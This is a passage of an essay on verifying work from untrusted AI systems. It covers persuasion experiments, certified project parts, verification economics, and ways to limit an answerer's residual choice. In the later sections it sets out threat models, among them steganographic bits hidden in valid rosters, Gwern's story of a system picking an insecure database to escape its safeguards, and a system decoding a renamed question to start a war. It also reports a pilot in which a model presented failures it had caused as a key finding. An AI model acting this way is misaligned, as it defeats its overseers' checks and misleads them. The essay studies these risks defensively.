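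The 11% comes from *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026), which used other large American cities to estimate how New York's traffic would have moved without the toll. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that the city's indicator, based on yellow taxis, fell, while the state's before-and-after figures rose. All three can be accurate because they measure different things, but an adviser could quote whichever one supports its advice.

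The forecasts had a mixed record. Cook and colleagues cite a survey in which 90% of economists expected the toll to reduce congestion substantially inside the zone. Most were unsure about the roads just outside it, where traffic also sped up. Official assessments had projected dirtier air near highways such as the Cross Bronx Expressway, but Warren (2026), in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*, reports that the city's health department found no increase in pollution in the first year.

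The other parts can also contain hidden value judgments. Cook and colleagues find that most of the benefit to drivers comes from small time savings on a huge number of trips that never enter the zone. Comparing those savings with the tolls requires putting a price on a minute. If the price depends on wages, a banker's minute counts for more than a cleaner's. The arithmetic may be correct, but a person who thinks everyone's time should count equally has good reason to reject the result.

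### Plans that sound good

Nobody has an agreed test for the whole answer, so people usually check whether it convinces them instead. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz's worry about Aaronson's genie applies here. The plans that people expect to solve climate change, for instance, differ from the plans that would solve it. Stephens-Davidowitz thought the problem would remain even for a fusion power plant with stated safety and efficiency requirements, because people are poor judges of safety and efficiency too.

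Suppose one plan in 1,000 would work, and reviewers approve 90% of the plans that would work and 1% of those that wouldn't. Out of a million plans, they would approve 900 that work and 9,990 that don't. A plan picked at random from the approved ones would have only about an 8% chance of working, and a hostile system could deliberately pick one of the 9,990 that don't work.

Stephens-Davidowitz also suggested scoring how good each plan seems and asking for one with nearly the highest score. This would raise the standard only for how good a plan seems, and the highest score might go to a plan that benefits from a mistake nearly all reviewers make.

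### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments can partly answer how easily an AI system can win approval. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or an AI system, and nobody told them which. The table shows how far human persuaders moved opinion compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further AI moved it.

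| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Four of the debaters were world champions. They had chosen the proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, but didn't significantly improve their results.

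AI seems to have won by saying more, making about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages as short and slow as the coached debaters', it made about 12, and its lead over them disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The share of false claims a participant heard barely correlated (0.05) with feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

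AI also persuaded participants to give more of a £1 bonus to charity. It raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers who had worked for a fundraising firm. These effects faded. AI's effect on opinion could still matter if a council votes the same week, but five to ten months after the policy conversations it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

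Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion outside a single survey session. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

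Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points. This may be partly because the topic seldom came up in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's persuasiveness in studies has carried over to the real world.

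But people who ask a system for policy advice have started that conversation themselves, so their situation is closer to the one that produced the 21 points.

These experiments show that approval can depend on how much argument people hear, whether or not it is accurate. The policy proposals had no known right answer, so some participants may have changed their minds for the better, and the experiments don't show that people approve plans that fail. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came closer to testing this. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued either for or against it. The systems moved belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. The participants in all these studies were members of the public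 in short conversations, whereas a city's transport department can take months, look up every claim and demand certificates where they exist.

Telling reviewers that they are dealing with an AI may not make them more careful. In experiments that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, an AI system wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less, because they doubted it could change its mind, and it persuaded them more. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that showing people the chatbot's instructions to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 issues tested. A system pursuing its own aims may have no such instructions to show.

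### Asking for the case against a plan

As a fix, Stephens-Davidowitz proposed also asking for an argument that would convince people the plan is bad. A hostile system would withhold the best such argument, so someone else has to look for it, perhaps a second AI system in a debate. This helps most when the objection points to something people can check. For example, if the plan counts the same revenue twice, anyone who sees the two entries can confirm the mistake. Costello and colleagues also found that a later correction could undo the effect of a conversation promoting a conspiracy theory.

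But people can also find an objection to a good plan convincing. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on housing, immigration and economic policy. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it. If advice works the same way, a skilled opponent could talk people out of nearly every plan. An opponent could also attack keeping the streets as they are, so rejecting every plan for change isn't a safe default.

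A city that counted only objections that come with a certificate would exclude empty rhetoric, but also the complaint that a proposed toll is unfair to nurses who have no train home. That complaint might be the best reason to change the plan.

### Whether values have a test

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, "this toll is unfair" may have a correct answer, but people would still need a way to recognize it, which could be a test that competent judges share. In 1951 the philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing such judges by their intelligence, knowledge and willingness to question their own biases. He ruled out choosing them by the principles they hold because that would make the test circular. People who fit his description still disagree about when a benefit to many justifies a cost to a few.

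A realist can reply that scientists also disagree for long periods about questions that have answers. Competent judges agree on some moral claims, such as that torturing someone for fun is wrong. A checker could use that agreement to reject plans that nearly everyone would condemn, but the agreement wouldn't be enough to settle whether to adopt a toll. Other realists identify goodness with something people can partly measure, such as welfare. That turns much of the question into one about the policy's effects, but nobody can certify the claim that welfare is all that matters.

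On another view, a judgment is right for a person if they would accept it after learning the facts and thinking carefully. Drake Thomas, another commenter on Aaronson's post, wanted to ask which ideas about well-being people would reach through such reflection. Thomas's check would still rely on persuasion, but with better judges. He would see whether thoughtful people find the answer convincing and whether anyone can talk them out of it.

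The person's later endorsement might be a firmer test. One commenter wanted to ask the genie for the information the asker would consider the most important of their life ten years later. Another would publish the genie's poems under a pen name and see what critics thought after five years. The pen name is useful because the critics would judge the poems without hearing the genie's arguments for them.

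Stockholm's congestion toll shows how later endorsement can work. Brookings' *Despite Trump’s orders, congestion pricing will win in the long run* describes a seven-month trial that began with less than 40% support. After the trial ended and congestion returned, residents voted to make the toll permanent. They had lived both with and without it, so they could compare the two.

The evidence from New York is weaker. Polls showed more support after the toll began, but Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025) notes that the pollster had changed the question. After nine months, 41% of New Yorkers still thought the toll should be removed, according to Brown Political Review's *In Tolls We Trust*. According to research that Cook and colleagues mention, voters' opinions improve because a toll's effects are hard for them to predict. If so, many of those who changed their minds had learned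 something about traffic but kept the same values.

Later endorsement also has problems that a trial can't solve. Some choices are irreversible, and people may come to approve of whichever option they took. Someone who has a child may be glad of it ten years later, but might have been just as glad to have stayed childless. A system that keeps advising people could also persuade them to endorse its earlier advice. Setting the question and the date beforehand, and asking people who haven't dealt with the system, would reduce that risk.

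### Certificates of consistency

Some philosophers think that moral judgments express attitudes and are neither true nor false, so there is no correct answer to certify. Even then, a checker can test whether someone's stated principles fit together. Suppose a council wants a toll that meets three conditions:

1. Every driver pays the same amount.
2. Drivers on low incomes pay nothing.
3. The toll raises money.

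If even one driver has a low income, that driver pays nothing, so by the first condition nobody pays, and the toll raises no money. This refutation proves that the council must give up at least one condition, but it doesn't show which one. As with forecasts, a set of principles can pass a consistency test and still be bad.

A checker can also test a plan against a principle. If the council says that nobody should spend more than 5% of their income on tolls, one commuter who earns $40,000 and pays the $9 toll 230 times a year is enough to show that the plan violates this principle, since the tolls total $2,070, or about 5.2% of the commuter's income.

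When people's values conflict, a city may let them vote, and voting rules have properties that people can state exactly. One proposed requirement, or axiom, is that an option that would beat each of the others in a two-way vote should win. Suppose 100 voters rank three options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | $15 toll | $9 toll | No toll |
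| 35 | No toll | $9 toll | $15 toll |
| 25 | $9 toll | No toll | $15 toll |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the city gets the $15 toll. But the $9 toll would beat the $15 toll by 60 to 40 and having no toll by 65 to 35. These ballots are a witness that the rule violates the axiom. Showing that another rule always satisfies the axiom requires a proof that covers every possible set of ballots. A machine can check such a proof.

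Neither certificate shows that the axiom is a good one. Someone might object that it ignores how strongly people feel, since the 40 voters who want a $15 toll may care far more than the rest. A city also can't demand every attractive axiom at once. Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that with three or more options, only a dictatorship can turn every set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and compare any two options using only how voters rank those two. The voters still have to decide which of these requirements to give up.

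## Splitting projects into certified parts and an unchecked remainder

Splitting a question into parts shows which parts of the answer people can check. In a project, someone also has to put the parts back together, and parts that pass their own checks can still fail when combined. The remainder is everything no certificate covers, and people must judge it for themselves or take it on trust.

### Staffing a hospital ward

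Suppose a hospital asks an untrusted system for software to staff one ward. The day has four six-hour blocks, and each nurse works two in a row. The system forecasts how many nurses each block needs, then proposes a roster with three nurses starting at midnight, five at 6 am, three at noon and two at 6 pm.

| Block | Nurses needed | Nurses on the roster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Midnight to 6 am | 4 | 5 |
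| 6 am to noon | 8 | 8 |
| Noon to 6 pm | 7 | 8 |
| 6 pm to midnight | 5 | 5 |

The roster uses 13 nurses. No roster can use fewer, because nobody works both the morning and the evening block, and those blocks need 8 + 5 = 13 nurses. This argument is a dual bound, and a ward manager can check it without a computer.

The system also delivers a program that assigns named nurses to the shifts, with a machine-checked proof. Somebody has to choose the priorities, such as using as few nurses as possible or letting nurses keep the same start time all year, which might take more nurses.

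| Part | What people can confirm | What it takes for granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | The figures follow from past records | The records show how much care patients needed |
| Roster | No roster with fewer than 13 nurses meets the figures | The figures hold every day, and every nurse turns up |
| Program | It follows the roster and never gives anyone more than two blocks in a row | Two blocks never exceed the legal limit of 12 hours |
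| Priorities | The roster follows them | They include everything that matters to staff and patients |

### How correct parts fail together

The forecast of eight nurses for the morning might be an average. If the ward needs 6, 8 or 10 nurses equally often, the average is right and the roster is provably the best for a need of eight, but the ward is still two nurses short one morning in three.

Sickness causes a similar problem, and the roster's optimality makes it worse. Each of the 13 nurses works either the morning or the evening block, and neither block has a spare nurse, so a single absence leaves a block short. If each nurse independently has a 5% chance of being off sick, at least one block is short on 49% of days.

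On the night the clocks go back, the block that starts at midnight lasts seven hours. Nurses who start at 6 pm or midnight then work 13 hours, which is over the legal limit, although the program does what its proof guarantees.

The forecast can even depend on the roster. If the ward used to turn patients away when it was short of staff, its records include only the patients it treated. A roster based on those records would make the shortage permanent, and next year's records would seem to confirm the forecast.

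Each certificate proves a statement of the form "if A, then G", where A is what it assumes and G is what it guarantees. Two certificates fit together if the guarantee of the first implies the assumption of the second. A machine can check this if both are written in the same formal language. For example, suppose the certificate for a staffing forecast guarantees that a ward needs eight nurses on average, and the certificate for the roster assumes that the ward never needs more than eight. The guarantee doesn't imply the assumption, so a checker would reject the combination.

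The hospital could then ask for a different forecast that gives, for each block, a number of nurses that is enough on at least 95% of days. Even if no two of the four blocks have their bad days together, the days when some block's number is too low make up at most 4 × 5% = 20% of the total. A roster that meets these numbers therefore provides enough nurses on at least 80% of days, if everyone turns up. This guarantee is weaker than the 95% for each block, and it still depends on a forecast that nobody can certify in advance.

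Fixing the mismatch may also raise a question about priorities. If the ward plans for ten nurses every morning, the smallest possible roster has 10 + 5 = 15 nurses. The hospital would then have to decide whether avoiding a shortage one morning in three is worth paying two more nurses every day, which no certificate can settle.

A checker can compare only the assumptions that someone has written down, and the program's specification may not include clock changes. Most software projects have many such gaps. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems were also outside what the proofs covered. The hospital could look for gaps by running the whole system on last year's records, including the sick days, and then trying it on one ward. These trials would probably expose the sickness problem within a week, but a trial in June would miss the clock change.

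### The arithmetic of the remainder

Suppose the project takes 100 working days, and certificates can cover 80 days' worth of the work. If the untrusted system does that part ten times faster, it takes 8 days. The other 20 days stay as they were, so the project takes 28 days, and the whole is about 3.6 times faster. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

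1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 80 of them spent on work that can be certified. If that work becomes ten times faster, the project takes 28 days. Even if the certified work took no time, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could never be more than five times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Once the project is down to 28 days, halving the unchecked remainder saves 10 days, while making the certified work instant saves only 8.

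Certificates also create work. If people need 10 days to write the specifications and check that the parts fit together, the project takes 38 days and is only 2.6 times faster.

The order of the work matters too. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a series of steps and let AI do several in a row before a person reviews the result. For example, AI might find the data, analyse it and draft a report, and a data scientist would then review only the report. Adding a step to the chain doesn't require another review, but it makes the final result less likely to be right.

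If each unbroken stretch of AI work on the hospital project needs a two-day review, the project takes 30 days when the 80 days of certifiable work form a single stretch and 44 days when they form eight. Demirer and colleagues found signs of this effect in data on which tasks people give to AI. Among workflows with the same share of steps that suit AI, people used AI for fewer steps when the suitable steps were more scattered. A machine can check certificates much faster than a person can review a report, so scattering should delay certified work less, though someone still has to check how the parts fit together.

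The speed-up formula can mislead because it assumes that people keep doing the same projects. If a project would take 1,000 days, 950 of them certifiable, making the certifiable part ten times faster cuts the total to 145 days. A hospital that would never have spent 1,000 days on the project might well spend 145, and an average over its past projects would not include this gain. The ward might also start comparing fifty rosters, each with different priorities, instead of drawing up one. Comparing them would lengthen the remainder, but the hospital would probably make a better choice.

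Output that is easy to generate can also add to the unchecked remainder. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) suggests that as AI agents generate more ideas for improving AI, labs may have to spend more time replicating and reviewing them.

### A model of the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this kind of reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that AI will make most work so cheap to do that growth will depend on how much of it people can verify. In their model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate is

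c_A = H / (K × (A + P)),

where H measures how complex the task is, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is private knowledge, such as a company's own data. The cost to verify is

c_H = w × t / S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time before an error would come to light, and S is the expert's experience. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, while an investor in start-ups may wait years to find out that a choice was bad. More computing power lowers the first cost but doesn't appear in the second. More experienced experts judge results sooner, but they may still cost more. An expert with twice the experience and three times the wage makes verification 1.5 times as expensive.

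Companies automate a task when c_A is below the wage, and they can afford to verify it when c_H is below some budget. This gives four kinds of work:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The hospital's roster belongs in the safe industrial zone. Its priorities probably belong in the runaway risk zone, because an AI system can propose them in seconds, but the hospital might take years to find out that they had driven nurses to quit.

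Catalini and colleagues make five main predictions:

- Agents will learn to do new tasks faster than people become able to check them.
- Pay will fall for tasks with measurable results, however prestigious those tasks are now.
- The supply of people who can check AI's work will shrink. Companies will hire fewer beginners, who used to gain experience through routine work, and experts will turn what they know into training data for their replacements.
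- Keeping AI systems aligned will take continual maintenance.
- Companies will profit from using unverified AI while everyone shares the risk. The economy may then produce more and more on paper but less of what people want.

A study cited as evidence for the third prediction found a 16% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with the prediction, but it doesn't show whether there will be too few experts in twenty years.

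The predictions depend on untested assumptions. Nobody has measured H for real tasks or shown that verification costs rise in proportion to t. The model also assumes that computing power is a fixed share of capital and that the amount of work agents can do is proportional to computing power.

How tightly the remainder limits growth also depends on how the model combines measurable and unmeasurable work. It uses a Cobb-Douglas form, which raises each to a power and multiplies the results. If the powers are 0.8 and 0.2, ten times as much measurable work produces 6.3 times as much effective labour, and a hundred times as much produces about 40 times. With an 80% share, Amdahl's law would never allow more than five times. The Cobb-Douglas form allows more because extra work of one kind can partly make up for a shortage of the other. This may be true of an economy, but thousands of extra rosters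 wouldn't make up for a missing decision about priorities. Catalini and colleagues say they chose the form because it is easy to work with and captures the main intuition.

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. It can hide the problem it is meant to reveal, because the two shares may cover different tasks. If both shares are 60%, the gap is zero. But if only 20% of all tasks are in both groups, another 40% are in the runaway risk zone, where agents can do the tasks cheaply but people can't afford to verify them.

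By their definitions, cheaper automation alone can't shrink the share of tasks that agents can do and people can verify. That share shrinks only if checking becomes more expensive relative to what people will pay for it. The argument therefore depends on the prediction that experience will disappear.

In the model, certificates shorten t, because a checker can test a proof in minutes, while a mistake could otherwise take years to surface. Catalini and colleagues count any check that a machine can perform as part of doing the task, so certified work no longer takes up experts' time. They warn against using AI to verify AI, because the two systems may share blind spots. A sound proof checker doesn't have this weakness, since it only applies fixed rules.

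### Code that passes tests

A few groups have measured how much work AI leaves for people, using tests and grades, which are weaker than certificates. A test covers only the cases somebody thought to try, and a grade depends on who gives it.

In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, AI agents fix problems in open-source software, and a fix counts as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written fixes from three projects without knowing who or what had written them. Maintainers decide what goes into a project's code, and these four would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

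That figure already allows for how strict and inconsistent the maintainers were. METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%. After this adjustment, the models' average score was still 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests.

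Maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke something else or didn't solve the original problem. Proofs against a complete specification would have caught the functional failures, but these projects have no such specification, and style would remain unchecked even if they had one.

Unlike most human programmers, the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest of the five models dates from late 2025. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the style problems. An earlier comparison, in which METR's own staff reviewed the code, covered only 18 tasks and one model, but the changes were much larger, averaging more than 500 lines compared with about 17 in the newer one.

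Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR found little of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed rejected fixes for 27 problems and found a valid fix for only one problem.

### Grades for research and office work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

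A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI did 65% of the work, since the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, a model set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the AI systems it was testing. A checker could have confirmed the 22% figure, but someone had to realize that the limit had caused the failures.

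Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. The team dropped one task, making a basic chart, because the best model usually produced an acceptable one on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates this step. The chart has no certificate, but a person can see at a glance whether it is good enough. Part of the remainder can therefore become easy to handle without becoming certifiable.

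*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on six models, including newer versions of the two that had done best. None met the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, so a top benchmark score doesn't mean a model can take over this work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed a larger share of research tasks without help in October than in March. The share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate, so the agents may have improved less than these figures suggest.

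Coding agents' success also varied greatly by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The agents did better on the task that is harder to certify. Deciding whether a training run looks unhealthy takes judgment, while code for running a model is fairly easy to specify because it should give the same results as a slower reference version.

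An agent that can finish a task may still be poor at deciding which tasks are worth doing. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI. In September the company said that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

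### How much useful work is certifiable?

No study has measured what share of useful work can be certified. The 80% used above is only an example, and the result depends heavily on it. The whole project could be at most twice as fast if half the work were certifiable, and at most 20 times as fast if 95% were.

The nearest existing figures are estimates of how much work is "exposed" to AI. GovAI's *Predicting AI's Impact on Work* explains that researchers usually start from task descriptions in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. They then ask experts which tasks AI could affect, or apply a set of rules to the descriptions. One such study, cited by Catalini and colleagues, estimated that about 80% of American workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed to language models. For AI research, Epoch AI has made a more detailed list of more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0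 to 5 for how far current systems automate it.

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises, so a task can count even if someone has to read every line of the result.

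All these figures describe what AI can do or is doing, not whether a simple checker could confirm the result. For example, an AI system can write a good letter of apology to a patient, but no checker can certify that the letter is good.

Researchers could measure the certifiable share directly by taking a sample of finished projects and trying to write a specification and obtain a certificate for each part. They would have to count the time spent on specifications, including wrong ones, and decide how finely to divide the projects. "Staff the ward" has no certificate as a single task, but if researchers divide it into four parts, the roster and the program each have one.

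The answer would also depend on how they weighted the parts. Choosing the ward's priorities might take one afternoon out of 100 days, about half a percent of the time, but a bad choice could make the rest of the work useless.

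## The answerer's influence when many answers pass

Many different rosters meet the hospital ward's requirements. Exactly 17 combinations of start times cover the ward with 13 nurses, and the checker would accept any of them. If the answerer also decides which nurse works which shift, about 4.8 million rosters pass. The check rules out wrong answers, but the answerer still chooses which acceptable answer to give and whether to answer at all. This remaining power is the answerer's residual influence.

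We can measure this influence in bits. A choice between two answers carries one bit, and each doubling of the number of answers adds another. If about a million answers pass (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), the choice can carry up to 20 bits. The ward's 4.8 million rosters allow about 22. With a new roster every day for a year, the answerer would have about 8,000 bits, enough to hide a 1,000-character message for another system that knows the code.

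### What one bit can do

The number of bits in a choice doesn't measure how much harm it can do. In a comment on Fischer's *How to safely use an optimizer*, the writer Gwern gives an example of harm from a single choice between two ordinary products. Someone asks an untrusted system for a plan to cure cancer, and the plan needs a database. MongoDB and PostgreSQL are both respectable choices, but in Gwern's story MongoDB comes with a default password that users forget to change. The system picks MongoDB, strangers copy the unprotected backups, and soon thousands of people are running the system without its safeguards.

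Fischer's post proposes discarding acceptable answers at random until few are left and letting the system choose only among those. Another commenter replied to Gwern that one bit gives the system much less influence in that setup, and Fischer agreed. The system can choose between two complete plans that happened to survive, but it can't freely set a particular feature. If half of all acceptable plans use MongoDB, there is a 75% chance that at least one of two random survivors does. Choosing between them can therefore raise the chance of MongoDB from 50% to 75%, but not to nearly 100%.

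A choice among k randomly selected answers can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most k. If one acceptable plan in a million leads to disaster, a choice between two raises the risk to at most two in a million. If 30% of acceptable plans lead to disaster, the same choice raises it to at most 51%. Counting bits shows how much the answerer could increase the risk, but someone still has to find out how dangerous a typical acceptable answer is.

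### Taking the choice away

The simplest remedy is to ask only questions with a single right answer, such as what the prime factors of a number are, but few practical questions are like that. In *Super intelligent AIs that don’t require alignment*, Halberstadt wanted a complete problem that always has exactly one solution but didn't know of any. Every other search problem could then be translated into it.

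The checker can also release one bit, "passed" or "not passed", and discard the certificate. This works well for theorems but, as a commenter on *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* pointed out, less well for designs. Learning that a molecular machine with certain properties is possible doesn't tell anyone how to build it.

In that post, Fischer proposes fixing in advance a rule that the answerer must give the shortest valid certificate, and the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short. For example, if the shortest valid certificates are 0110, 0111 and 1010, the answerer must give 0110. The checker can find this certificate by asking yes-or-no questions.

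1. Is there a certificate with fewer than four digits? No.
2. Is there one with four digits? Yes.
3. Does one of these start with 0? Yes.
4. With 00? No, so the first two digits are 01.
5. With 010? No, so the first three are 011.
6. Is 0110 valid? Yes.

The answerer proves a "yes" by submitting any certificate that fits, which the checker tests and discards. Proving a "no" requires a refutation or an interactive proof, which may take far more work than finding a certificate. A 10-kilobyte program has 80,000 bits, so extracting it one bit per question takes about 80,000 questions, and a single "no" that the answerer can't prove stops the process.

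The rule may also select a bad answer. The shortest program that meets a specification could be slow and unreadable, and it could lack every precaution that the specification's writers forgot to require. It could then cause harm that nobody intended.

In Halberstadt's remedy, the answerer still chooses which answer to give, but the asker tries to hide what that choice will do. The asker turns the question into one about matching two networks, renames all their points at random, and translates the answer back once it arrives. The answerer can't easily tell whether matching point 5 with point 12 puts a nurse on the night shift or sends a truck to a warehouse.

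Renaming the points hides their labels but not the pattern of links between them. Halberstadt imagines a system noticing that many of its questions contain the same large pattern, which is all of Wikipedia. The system decodes it and finds an article about itself that describes a common test problem. When that problem comes up, the system works out how the asker renamed the points and picks a solution that starts a war. This scenario is far-fetched, but a commenter made the same point more simply by saying that a system regains its influence if it can predict the original question. Renaming also deprives an honest system of useful context.

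### Proving that an answer is the canonical one

A canonical answer is the one that a fixed rule picks out from all the acceptable ones. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, study how an untrusted answerer can prove that it has given the canonical answer. In their definition, every question x that has a solution has one canonical solution s(x), and the proof must meet these conditions:

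- An honest answerer can get the checker to output s(x) with probability at least 2/3.
- Whatever a dishonest answerer does, the checker outputs s(x) or rejects with probability at least 2/3.
- If x has no solution, the checker rejects with probability at least 2/3.

The asker can make errors as rare as they like by repeating the proof. Such a proof is called "pseudo-deterministic" because the result looks as if the question had only one answer.

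Goldwasser and colleagues' main example is finding a renaming that turns one network into another. Two rings of six points have 12 such renamings, because a ring looks the same after any of six rotations, with or without a flip. To find the alphabetically first one, the checker marks point 1 of the first ring and a candidate partner in the second, then tests whether the marked networks match. A renaming proves a match, and the secret coin-toss test for telling networks apart can prove that there is none. The first candidate that matches is the right partner. The checker then repeats this for each remaining point in order. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a fixed number of rounds is enough, however large the networks.

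Harder problems probably need longer conversations. For any problem in NP, sum-check lets the answerer prove that its solution comes first alphabetically, but the number of rounds grows with the size of the problem, whereas proving that the solution is correct takes only one message. If a fixed number of rounds were enough for any NP-complete problem, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite tower of complexity classes built on NP and coNP, would collapse to its third level. Most complexity theorists doubt that it collapses. Halberstadt's ideal problem would also collapse the hierarchy, because translating its single solution back would give every satisfiable formula a canonical assignment that a checker could confirm from one message.

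For linear programs, the extra cost is small. Suppose both of the workshop's products earn $2,000 per batch, and the only limits are x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 3. Every plan with x + y = 4 then earns $8,000, so the answerer can choose any x from 0 to 3. Let the rule be to prefer the largest x. The checker adds a tiny bonus for x and asks for the plan that maximizes 2.01x + 2y. Doubling the first limit and adding 0.01 times the second gives

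2.01x + 2y ≤ 8.03.

Only x = 3, y = 1 reaches this bound, so the kind of dual certificate that proves a plan optimal also proves it canonical. *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2019) shows that this works for every linear program with an optimal plan. With d variables and constraints, checking takes about d² steps, while the fastest known way to solve the problem takes roughly d^2.37.

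They also explain that users of encryption systems might need such a proof, because many of these systems use public numbers that one authority chooses for everyone. The authority could pick numbers that pass every published test but contain a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only it can exploit. If it has to prove that its numbers are the canonical ones, it can't choose them for their trapdoor. Users must still trust whoever wrote the rule for which numbers are canonical, although a rule like "the first in numerical order" is hard to manipulate.

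### Filtering answers at random

Fischer's random filter is meant for questions with a huge number of acceptable answers, only a small share of which are dangerous. The asker randomly picks a hash function, a rule that gives every possible answer a code from 1 to m, and accepts only answers that meet the specification and have code 1.

Suppose a billion answers are acceptable, a thousand of them are dangerous, and the filter keeps one in a million. On average, about 1,000 acceptable answers and 0.001 dangerous ones remain, so the chance that any dangerous answer survives is at most 0.1%. The number of acceptable answers that survive has a mean of 1,000 and a variance just under 1,000. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that none survives is at most the variance divided by the square of the mean, which is also less than 0.1%. This argument only requires the codes of any two answers to be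 independent, so the asker can use a hash function with a short description.

The filter makes the answerer's job harder. A system that can only find acceptable answers one by one would have to find about a million before one passed. Fischer compares this to the proof of work that blockchains require.

Trivial variations can defeat the filter. If a program may include a comment with 30 free binary digits, every dangerous program has about a billion versions, and about 1,000 of those will pass. The asker has to prevent such variations, for instance by banning comments and fixing the names of variables, or count every version when choosing m.

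The main practical difficulty is choosing m, which must be far larger than the number of dangerous answers and far smaller than the number of acceptable ones. Nobody knows either number. Fischer suggests studying similar, easier problems, and expects a wide margin for error because a plan to take over the world is so hard to devise.

| The filter keeps one answer in | Acceptable answers left, on average | Dangerous answers left, on average |
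| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 10 | 0.00001 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 |
| 10 | 100 million | 100 |

### Are dangerous answers rare?

At best, the filter is as good as picking an acceptable answer at random, so the method depends on dangerous answers being a tiny share of the acceptable ones. If the share is 1%, even a filter that leaves one answer on average carries about a 1% risk of a dangerous answer each time the system answers.

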